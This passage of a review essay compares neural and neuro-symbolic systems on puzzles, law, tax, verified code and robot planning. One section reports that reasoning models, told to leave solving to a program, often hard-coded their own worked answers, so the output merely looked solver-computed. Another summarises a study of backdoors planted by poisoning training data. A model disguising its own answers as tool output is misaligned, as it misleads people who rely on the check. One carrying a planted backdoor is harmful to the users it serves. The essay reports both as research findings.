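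AKOrN was a strong baseline in 2024 but no longer the strongest by August 2026, when the position paper appeared. *C-voting* (April 2026) presents a network that beat AKOrN on every task tested, even with a single attempt per puzzle. The baseline's architecture also matters, because almost any neuro-symbolic method could look impressive against a plain transformer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested networks trained on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles that require a lot of trial and error. A plain transformer solved almost none of the 500 test puzzles, while a transformer that applied the same layers repeatedly solved 51.4 per cent. On the same collection, the network in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reached 96.1 per cent by taking a majority vote over 20 attempts.

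The Sudoku-Extreme results do not refute the claim, because none of them involves a distribution shift. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), a very small network scored 99.3 per cent on boards with 17 to 34 clues, but it had trained on boards in that range, so this result does not refute the claim either. The result does suggest that AKOrN's errors came largely from the gap between training and test puzzles, since a network can learn to solve sparse boards when it has seen enough of them.

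Two other experiments did change the kind of puzzle, with opposite results. The network in *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) trained on Sudoku-Extreme and then solved all but one puzzle from an unfamiliar collection, but those puzzles were much easier. The network in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) solved 93.7 per cent of ordinary 9 × 9 puzzles but none of the 16 × 16 or 25 × 25 ones, although it filled in about half of the empty cells correctly at 16 × 16. This failure on larger grids is better evidence for Kong and colleagues than the figures they use, because the rules stay the same and a person can give them to a solver by changing one number.

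Kong and colleagues' main neuro-symbolic example is NeurASP, in which a network reads the clues from an image and a solver fills in the grid. Its 100 per cent score applies to the clues as the network reads them. The score therefore follows from the design and does not measure robustness, since a misread clue gives the solver the wrong puzzle. Kong and colleagues also point out that NeurASP needed 25 training examples, while the Recurrent Relational Network needed 216,000. However, people gave NeurASP the rules, and the other network had to learn them. Kong and colleagues accept this and reply that not having to learn the rules is the advantage, which is fair when somebody already knows them.

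*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) makes a more even comparison. A network learned the rules of Sudoku from solved grids, and a solver then used those rules to solve all 1,000 puzzles it was given, each with 17 clues, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. The training data included sparse boards, so the experiment did not test distribution shift, but it shows that a solver can be as exact with learned rules as with supplied ones.

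Kong and colleagues go too far in also claiming that extra computation gives a neural solver no way of distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. AKOrN computes an energy that tends to be lower for correct boards. Running the network for longer raised its accuracy on sparse boards from 17 to 52 per cent, and picking the lowest-energy answer from 4,096 attempts raised it to 89.5 per cent. Such a signal helps in choosing among answers but cannot guarantee that any one of them is correct. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 wrong answers that a different network gave to maze problems and found that the network had assigned high confidence to 71 of them.

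As a remedy, Kong and colleagues propose accepting the network's board if it passes a check and otherwise calling a solver. This guarantees a correct board, but Sudoku is a poor example of the design's value. By their figures, the network takes about 10 milliseconds, while a good solver takes about 3 microseconds on a typical puzzle and 42 microseconds on the hardest. Once the clues are in digital form, the network only adds delay. The design makes more sense where exact solving is slow. Kong and colleagues cite a delivery-routing problem in which one neural method produced infeasible routes 38 per cent of the time and another, which repeatedly refined its routes, did so 0.03 per cent of the time. However, the two methods differ in more than the checking.

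### Rejecting impossible outputs

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rules protect a system against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by tampering with its training data. It is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field. DeepProbLog and a neural baseline had the same image-processing network, training data and optimisation, and each experiment was repeated five times. The two systems were about equally accurate on normal images.

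In one task, the system reads a handwritten digit and multiplies it by a known number from 0 to 9. No such product equals 13, and DeepProbLog never gave that answer. Under the three attack methods that worked on the arithmetic tasks, the baseline answered 13 in an average of 60 to 89 per cent of attempts. When the attacker's target was 0, the rules gave no protection, because a digit misread as 0 makes every product 0. The attacks then succeeded against DeepProbLog more than 90 per cent of the time.

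The driving task showed the same pattern. DeepProbLog never produced the contradictory command to both go forward and stop, while the baseline produced it in 42 to almost 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the method. For permitted commands, such as going forward, the two systems were about equally vulnerable. A wrong but permitted command to go forward could easily be more dangerous than a contradictory one.

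For cases between these extremes, Corallo and colleagues show how to calculate the protection in advance. Suppose the network must add a known number to the digit in an image, and the attack's target is 9. If tampering makes the network read every image as a 4, the sum is 9 only when the known number is 5, which happens about one time in ten. The same holds for any other misreading, so the attack can succeed on at most about 10 per cent of inputs. The measured average was 9.9 per cent. In a task about matching items of clothing, the rules allowed a bag with almost anything, so the calculated limit for that target was 81 per cent. The attacks succeeded 75 per cent of the time. The limit assumes that tampering always produces the same misreading.

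Rules gave much less protection when any wrong answer would satisfy the attacker. On addition, one attack method succeeded 93 per cent of the time against DeepProbLog and 98 per cent against the baseline, while another succeeded 86 per cent of the time against DeepProbLog and 56 per cent against the baseline. There was almost no difference on the driving task. Multiplication was the exception. Attacks there succeeded much less often than against the baseline, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to the large number of possible answers.

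The network inside DeepProbLog still learned the hidden behaviour. It represented tampered images as a distinct group even when they made up only 1 per cent of the training data. Anyone who reused that network with different rules would also get the hidden behaviour. The experiment's conditions also favoured the rules, because the attacker could not change the known number, the rules or any labels for the intermediate symbols.

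### Measuring the symbols themselves

A system can be perfectly accurate and consistent while taking a reasoning shortcut, like the network that swaps 0 and 1 and still gets every XOR answer right. Detecting this requires measuring the symbols separately. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built rsbench, a set of tasks for doing so, with measures of how well a network's symbols match the true ones and formal procedures that determine whether a task allows shortcuts. Using it, they found that getting high-quality symbols is "a far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models, so the rules alone had not made the symbols trustworthy.

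An earlier study, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), found shortcuts in artificial and real-world tasks. Its remedies worked for some models and tasks but not others.

Few comparisons report these measurements. Corallo and colleagues used a driving task from rsbench, and both of their systems scored about 83 per cent on normal images. That score covers only the driving commands, not the 21 road conditions behind them, so DeepProbLog may have derived some correct commands from incorrectly identified road conditions. Lazzari and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their training data had labels for every kind and relation.

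### From small tasks to larger ones

Small artificial tasks are good for establishing cause and effect. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, used computer-drawn shapes to ask whether a red shape was above a blue circle. They chose artificial images to separate reasoning from the difficulties of perception and from accidental patterns in the data. Corallo and colleagues found that only the system with rules never answered 13, and they could be confident that the rules were responsible because almost everything else was the same.

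The size of the benefit is much harder to generalize to other settings. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that began with 172 papers, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) warn that researchers often tailor toy tasks to the strengths of a new method. They consider such tasks unsuitable for comparisons. Training time also varies widely between neuro-symbolic systems. On the shapes task, Sinha and colleagues measured 755 milliseconds per example for DeepProbLog and 13 for Scallop, a similar system.

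An experiment that could guide investment would need a current neural baseline, data from real use, and rules written by people, including any mistakes they make. It would also have to count the hours spent writing those rules. Lazzari and colleagues name real-world data as a next step for their method, but say the main obstacle is compiling larger ontologies into circuits.

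## Experiments on language models with solvers and checkers

In most of the experiments so far, people wrote the rules, and the network only supplied a few symbols, such as digits or road conditions. A language model can turn a question in ordinary prose into a whole formal problem and pass that to a solver. But it can also answer the question by reasoning in words, so the neural baseline is stronger too. A solver makes no mistakes in logic, so the comparison depends mostly on how often the model writes the right formal problem.

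### From a question to a checked answer

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese contract law. Chen and Zhou sign a form in which they agree to conclude a service contract within thirty days. At the deadline, Chen refuses without cause, and the question is whether Zhou can claim damages. The language model reads the story and writes four formal facts: the document is a subscription form, it promises a future contract, it identifies the parties and the subject, and Chen refused to conclude the main contract. A solver then applies three legal rules to conclude that the form counts as a preliminary contract, that Chen has therefore broken a duty to conclude the main one, and that Zhou can claim damages. The model also formalises the story a second time, and the system abstains if the two versions lead to different answers.

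A different kind of error can enter at each step.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Read | The model overlooks or misreads a fact, such as a good reason for Chen's refusal |
| Formalise | The formal statement is well formed but means something else |
| Solve | The solver rejects the program or runs out of time |
| Check | The second formalisation repeats the mistake in the first |
| Answer or abstain | The model misreports the solver's result, or the system withholds a right answer |

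Solver failures are usually easy to notice because the solver returns no answer. Errors in reading and formalising the problem are harder to catch. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) let models revise their programs up to five times after an error message. This fixed most of the crashes but did little for programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. When the researchers examined a sample of failures by hand, they found that most came from wrongly written constraints. In one case, the model had treated the start of a time slot as its end. A solver cannot detect such a mistake because the wrong constraint is still valid logic.

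The choice of formal language also affects accuracy. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports a test on rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". The system scored 92.9 per cent with answer-set programming, a language designed for such rules, and 35.8 per cent with SMT, a more widely used type of solver. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. On large logic-grid puzzles, the system did better with SMT, scoring 84.0 per cent against 75.2 per cent with answer-set programming.

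### When a solver pays off

Suppose the formalisation is right 95 per cent of the time and the solver is exact. The system is then 95 per cent accurate, however many steps the solution takes. A model that reasons in words and makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps gets through n steps correctly with probability 0.99^n. This is 95.1 per cent for five steps and 94.1 per cent for six, so the solver is ahead from the sixth step on. If the model makes an error in only 0.1 per cent of its steps, it stays ahead for 51 steps. In general, for formalisation accuracy p and an error rate e per step, the two methods break even at

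n = ln p / ln(1 − e)

Better neural models therefore shrink the range of problems on which a solver helps, unless formalisation improves too. If formalisation errors also fell tenfold, from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the break-even point would return to about five steps.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that any one of them makes the answer wrong. But a model may correct an earlier mistake, which makes long chains of reasoning more reliable than the calculation implies. Errors can also cluster on particular problems. For example, both methods are likely to fail if the model misreads the question.

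Formalisation is also unlikely to stay 95 per cent accurate on longer problems, because they have more statements to translate. If a problem has one statement to translate for every step of reasoning, its length gives neither method an advantage, and using a solver is more accurate only if the model translates statements more reliably than it draws inferences. Amonkar and colleagues found that formalisation gets worse as problems grow. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, models that wrote Python programs were less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest.

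### Where the advantage has shrunk

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested an early model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on CLUTRR, a set of questions about how two people in a short story are related, and CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of coloured objects. The model either reasoned in words or extracted the relationships or objects and passed them to a program, which worked out the answer. As the questions required more steps, accuracy with the program stayed high, while reasoning in words fell behind. Overall, with the program, the model answered 76.0 per cent of CLUTRR questions and 76.5 per cent of CLEVR questions correctly.

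This result is now mainly of historical interest, because models have become much better at reasoning in words. Stein and colleagues also had people write the programs. They warn that on complicated tasks such as CLEVR, a model that writes its own program may do worse than one that answers directly. In one CLUTRR story, a model extracted the right relationships, but even the human-written program could not deduce the answer from them.

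*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on US tax law with twelve models, the newest from late 2025. Each model either answered directly, with the statutes in its prompt, or translated the facts of the case into Prolog, a logic programming language. For the Prolog version, people had already written the statutes as code. Some questions asked for the exact amount of tax and others for a yes or no. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the models.

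| Model | Amount, in words | Amount, with Prolog | Yes/no, in words | Yes/no, with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7 | 81.3 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 86.8 |

From GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on tax amounts rose by 71 percentage points when the models reasoned in words, but by only 5 points when they used Prolog. The models' reasoning improved much faster than their ability to translate problems into Prolog, so most of the solver's advantage disappeared, which is consistent with the break-even calculation. On the yes/no questions, all twelve models did better reasoning in words than using Prolog.

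The solver had a larger advantage on unfamiliar law. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the figures in both the statutes and the cases, and retested the yes/no questions that require calculation. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99 to 75 per cent when it reasoned in words, but stayed at 98 with Prolog. On tax amounts, GPT-5.1 fell from 82 to 66 per cent in words and from 83 to 77 with Prolog. One likely reason is that the models had seen the original test during training. Gemini 3 Pro was very good at picking out the original wording of a case from among paraphrases, much better than GPT-4o.

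The altered test favours Prolog in one respect, because the researchers produced the new correct answers by running the Prolog version of the statutes. Where that version departs from the written law, a model that reads the law correctly loses marks. The researchers also did not test a model that could write and run its own code, which would have been a stronger baseline.

When the model has to formalise the whole problem, the solver's advantage can disappear. Amonkar and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5, scheduling problems, trip plans and logic puzzles, without supplying any rules in code. The models did worse when they wrote a program than when they reasoned in words in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, this happened in 12 of 16 combinations. In the tax and CLUTRR experiments, by contrast,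 people had already formalised the part of the problem that stays the same from one question to the next. A solver therefore looks most useful where an organisation applies the same rules to thousands of cases and has the resources to write those rules out carefully once.

### Abstentions and shared errors

A system that can abstain may be useful even if it gives fewer right answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues quote results by William Jurayj and colleagues, who in 2025 had GPT-5 calculate tax amounts. When it answered directly, it was right 76 per cent of the time and wrong 24 per cent. When it used Prolog and statutes that people had coded, it was right 50 per cent of the time, wrong 2 per cent, and gave no answer in the other 48 per cent. A tax office might well prefer the second system if it has staff to handle the unanswered cases.

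Li and colleagues' tests of CPUNeSy, the system with the contract example, show this trade-off in more detail. They used five language models and 240 legal questions that each require two to four rules. Half of the questions are missing one link in the argument, so the right answer is no. The baseline is the better of two ways of reasoning in words, with and without the relevant rules in the prompt. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts as an error. The last column gives the percentage correct among the questions that the system answered.

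| Model | In words | Solver, one formalisation | Solver, two that must agree | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 87.9 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 100 |
| K2.6 | 88.3 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 99.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.9 | 96.2 | 92.9 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek | 84.6 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 88.0 |

The full system beat the baseline for K3 and K2.6, matched it for GLM-5.2, and scored 7.9 points below it for DeepSeek and Qwen. Almost all of the gain came from the solver. Requiring two formalisations to agree reduced the number of right answers for every model, because the system abstained more often. This requirement may still be worthwhile for GLM-5.2, since the system abstained on about 6 per cent of questions and was almost always right on the rest.

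For DeepSeek, the agreement rule caught few errors. A single formalisation failed to give the right answer on about one question in six. If two formalisations failed independently, both would be wrong on about 7 of the 240 questions, but 36 wrong answers passed the test. The model tends to misread a story the same way each time, so its second formalisation often repeats the first mistake. Li and colleagues prove that more votes cannot solve this, because as the number of formalisations grows, the error rate approaches the proportion of questions on which the formalisations share a misreading.

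Some shared errors arose in an earlier version of the test because K3 could write any statement, including the conclusion it was supposed to derive. Both formalisations were wrong on 9 of the 240 questions in that version. When the prompt limited K3 to the basic facts of the story, none of its 233 answers was wrong.

Li and colleagues also had a language model compare each formal fact with the source document. On a test about the contents of contracts, 252 of DeepSeek's wrong answers had passed the agreement rule. The extra check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 right answers. Ignoring the cost of computing, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.8 times as much harm as an abstention.

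The best use of an abstention may be to send the question elsewhere. On medical calculations from patients' notes, DeepSeek with the solver answered two thirds of the questions and got 95.2 per cent of those right. With abstentions counted as errors, it scored 63.5 per cent, far below the 85.5 per cent that the same model scored when it was given the formulas and answered in words. But when the model answered the abstained questions in words, the combined score was 90.4 per cent. It got only about 81 per cent of those questions right, so the agreement rule had done well at separating easy questions from hard ones. A hospital could instead send the abstained questions to a doctor.

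A program can also repeat an error from the model's own reasoning. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block stacking. The models were instructed to leave the solving to the program, but in 85 per cent of attempts the model began to work out the solution in words. About 9 per cent of the programs that ran then used some or all of that solution instead of computing it. When the solution was wrong, all 19 programs that simply printed it were wrong too. In these cases the model had bypassed the solver, but the output looked like any other program's.

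Even programs that computed the answer themselves repeated some of the model's errors. In 84 cases, the model reached a wrong answer in words and then wrote a program that searched for the answer from scratch. The program was right in about a third of these cases, but it gave the same wrong answer in 37 of the 84. Agreement between a model's reasoning and its program is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it appears.

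To stop the models from solving the problem in advance, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places with placeholders and gave the real values to the program only when it ran. On two scheduling tasks, this removed 97 per cent of the solving in words without lowering accuracy. The method ensures that the symbolic part determines the answer, but it works only for problems whose values can change without changing the structure.

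### Code with machine-checked proofs

Code written by language models can be checked unusually strictly. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into the code, a specification of what the code must do, and a proof that it does so. A proof checker such as Lean or a verifier such as Verus or Dafny then accepts or rejects the proof. The verifiers use a solver for much of this work.

Models have become much better at writing such proofs within a few months. *VeriContest* (2026), a set of 1,007 programming-competition problems, appeared in May. The strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of the problems and correct specifications for 57.2 per cent. Given both the code and the specification, it produced a valid proof for only 13.8 per cent. It produced all three from a plain description for 6.8 per cent. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and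 colleagues, 2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the benchmark. This took about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

The two results are not directly comparable. The original test allowed one attempt in Verus, whereas Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company makes the verifier they used, translated the problems into Lean and let the model revise its proofs. Better models still seem to explain much of the gain. When the researchers tested Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one. On a sample of ten Lean theorems, four of the nine models they tested proved all ten at every setting, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, proved none with the same tools.

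All these proofs depend on specifications that people wrote beforehand. One problem asks for a function that reverses the digits of a whole number and returns 0 if the result is too large for the computer's 32-bit format. Reversing 1,999,999,999 gives 9,999,999,991, which is too large. If the specification left out this case, the function could return any number for it and the proof checker would still accept the program, because the proof would be correct for the incomplete specification.

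VeriContest looks for such gaps by running each specification on correct outputs, which it must accept, and on altered outputs, which it must reject. This catches an omission only if a test case exposes it. Many benchmarks avoid the problem by supplying the specification. Of the eight that *P³* (2026) compares, only two require the model to write it. A high score on the other six is evidence only of skill at proving, or at coding and proving. One of these six, DafnyBench, only requires the model to restore missing hints for the verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 89 per cent on it.

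Stating a result formally can be harder for a model than proving it. *FormalTCS* (2026) tested this in August on theorems from theoretical computer science. No model scored above 11.2 on writing the formal statement of a theorem. When people supplied the statement, models proved up to 28.7 per cent of the theorems within eight attempts. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which used a logic textbook, also found that models fell far short on every part of the task. Proving has an advantage because a model can keep trying until the checker accepts a proof, whereas no checker can confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended.

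Translation between programming languages adds another risk. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that a language model may change a program's meaning when rewriting it in the verifier's language. The proof may then apply to a slightly different program from the one in use. A translator that follows fixed rules reduces this risk. Serbanuta and colleagues used one for the code and found no difference between the original and translated programs on 19,555 test cases.

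They had more trouble with the specifications. A fixed translator could handle 768 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the other 239. Test cases confirmed 658 of the resulting specifications. An AI agent reviewed the remaining 349, in part by sampling, and found no errors. So even with every theorem proved, some of the assurance depends on a language model's interpretation of the theorems.

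## Experiments on planning and robot control

Like a proof, a plan can be ruined by one wrong step. Classical planners are symbolic programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. They usually read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL defines each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards.

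In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The only action is to move a disk. Its preconditions are that nothing lies on the disk and the destination is either an empty peg or a larger disk with nothing on it. Its effects are that the disk is in its new place and whatever lay under it is free. The rules are the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

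A robot must also carry out the actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words directly into small robot movements. It does not write out a plan that a person or program could check first.

### A robot that plays Towers of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision-language-action model (VLA) with a neuro-symbolic system on Towers of Hanoi, which a simulated robot arm played with coloured blocks on three platforms. The VLA was π0, a pretrained model with public weights. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of it on 300 demonstrations. One copy received the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received short commands, such as "Pick the red block", in the order of a correct plan.

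The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block. People labelled the moves and indicated which states were the same, and a solver used this information to derive a PDDL description of the puzzle. During play, an object detector locates the blocks, a planner chooses the moves, and small neural networks carry them out. Each network receives only the positions of the objects involved in the current move.

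| | π0, one command | π0, correct plan supplied | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks, not seen in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

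The paper reports 50 trials for each result, but 95 per cent of 50 is 47.5, so at least one figure must come from a different number of trials. The gap is still too large to be luck, because a measured success rate of 34 per cent over 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of roughly 22 to 48 per cent.

Training the neuro-symbolic system took 1.2 per cent of the energy used to fine-tune π0. Including π0's original training would widen the gap. However, the researchers fine-tuned π0 for the default 30,000 steps, which may be more than the task required. In use, the neuro-symbolic system consumed about 8 per cent as much energy as π0 per attempt on single moves and 10 per cent on the three-block puzzle. Tufts University's own article, *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, gives a more favourable figure of 5 per cent.

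Most of the difference on the three-block puzzle seems to come from how reliably each system makes single moves, rather than from planning. If each of the puzzle's seven moves succeeded independently at the measured single-move rate, the neuro-symbolic system would finish 0.99^7 = 93 per cent of games, π0 with one command would finish 0.87^7 = 38 per cent, and π0 with a supplied plan would finish 0.596^7 = 3 per cent. The actual results were 95, 34 and 0 per cent. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements, and giving it a perfect plan did not help.

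Four blocks take 15 moves, so the same calculation predicts a 12 per cent success rate for π0 with one command, but it never succeeded. Both copies tended to repeat the movements of the three-block game, in which the first block goes to the right-hand platform instead of the middle one. The second copy did this even though its instructions named the middle platform. A planner alone would not fix this failure to generalise.

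The baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. In earlier work by π0's developers, splitting a task into short commands improved performance, but Duggan and colleagues found the opposite, which they did not expect. They also fine-tuned π0 with a default setting intended for a different data format, though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern. They argue that even a better-tuned VLA would probably need far more energy and training time.

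The neuro-symbolic system received the puzzle's rules implicitly, through training data that included the feasible transitions between states. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the underlying method, assumes that the graph of these transitions is complete and free of errors. The ban on putting a larger block on a smaller one is implicit in such a graph, because no transition breaks it. π0, by contrast, had to infer this rule from demonstrations of correct play. A complete graph is practical for three blocks, which have only 27 legal arrangements, but would be much harder to produce for a busy kitchen.

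A better test of the planner's contribution would keep the neuro-symbolic system's movement controllers and replace only the planner. The researchers could have run this test with GPT-5. They gave it the rules in words with pictures of the start and goal, and it produced an optimal plan in 84 per cent of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest. If the controllers had followed those plans, and planning and movement errors were independent, the robot might have solved roughly 0.84 × 0.95 = 80 per cent of three-block puzzles without a symbolic planner, although GPT-5 took about a minute per plan.

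Matthias Scheutz, who leads the Tufts laboratory, and his co-authors recommend neuro-symbolic designs for tasks with explicit procedural constraints, such as industrial assembly. Tufts University calls the system a proof of concept. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, treats the experiment as vindication of an earlier Apple paper on the limits of language models, and says he would rather spend the next trillion dollars on hybrid approaches than on language models. He also cautions that the Tufts system is purpose-built and that neuro-symbolic AI is "not a panacea". The four-block result gives some support to his reading of the experiment, but the three-block result gives little, because an arm missing a block is not an error in reasoning.

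### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including Towers of Hanoi. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well within their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

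Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. A Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens, or word fragments, per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. The limit cannot explain most of the failures, which began at around eight disks. Lawsen accepted this and argued instead that the models chose to stop early, since some wrote that they were cutting the list short. But Shojaee and colleagues reported that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically came within the first 100 of the 1,023 moves.

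*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

Lawsen was right to object to another puzzle, river crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without certain combinations being left together. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat, yet the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to find a solution. They later dropped those cases, noting that the models already failed with three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat, which has far fewer solutions. The number of pairs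 is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

The two sides also disagreed about tools. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, and that running a well-known program is no evidence of reasoning. Someone who only needs the right moves has no reason to forbid the program, so the original experiment is best read as evidence of how the neural baseline performs without tools.

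### Small errors over many steps

A sudden collapse does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If it makes an error in one move out of 1,000, its chance of completing the 127 moves needed for seven disks is 0.999^127, or 88 per cent. That chance falls to 36 per cent with ten disks and 2 per cent with twelve, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the error rate per move stays the same.

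In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. They found that accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain difficulty. They take abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they think genuine reasoning would decline gradually. But their own formula for Towers of Hanoi, which multiplies together the chances of success at each step, also produces an abrupt collapse.

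*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) presents evidence that errors accumulate. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that the models could not reproduce a memorised solution. The decline in accuracy matched a model of small random errors. However, a constant error rate does not fit all the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but with eight disks its first error typically came at around move 40. At that error rate, it would have failed about half the five-disk puzzles.

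Repetition can remove errors if they are small and independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each call gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned a single move. Ordinary code discarded badly formatted or very long answers and repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

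In the simplest case, with one right answer and one wrong one, the chance that the vote picks the wrong answer is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

where p is the chance that one answer is right and k is the required lead. For p = 0.999 and k = 3, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1 per cent. Without voting, an error would be practically certain. The calculation depends on independence, which held much better here than for the legal questions on which DeepSeek repeated its own misreadings. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The experiment also tested only whether the model could follow a known strategy, which a short program does faster and without error.

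### Language models against classical planners

Planning competitions are a harder test, because the solver must find a strategy. Early language models did very badly, especially when researchers renamed objects and actions. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), researchers changed "pick up" to "attack" and "stack" to "overcome" in a block-stacking problem. This makes no difference to a classical planner, since each action's preconditions and effects stay the same. A language model trained for planning produced no valid plans and tended to answer with the original action names.

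*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports very different results for newer models. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking, deliveries and elevator scheduling. Some tasks needed more than 1,000 actions. The language models had one attempt at each task and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per task. A checking program verified every plan. The researchers then repeated the tests with all the names replaced by random strings. Their current results, which include a model from 2026, are below.

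| System | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu were strong opponents, since each won a track of the 2023 competition. With the names scrambled, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer. In four of the eight domains, Gemini often identified the underlying problem from its structure, which could have let it use solutions learned in training. This does not seem to explain its success, because its score fell by 7 tasks in those four domains and by 7 in the other four.

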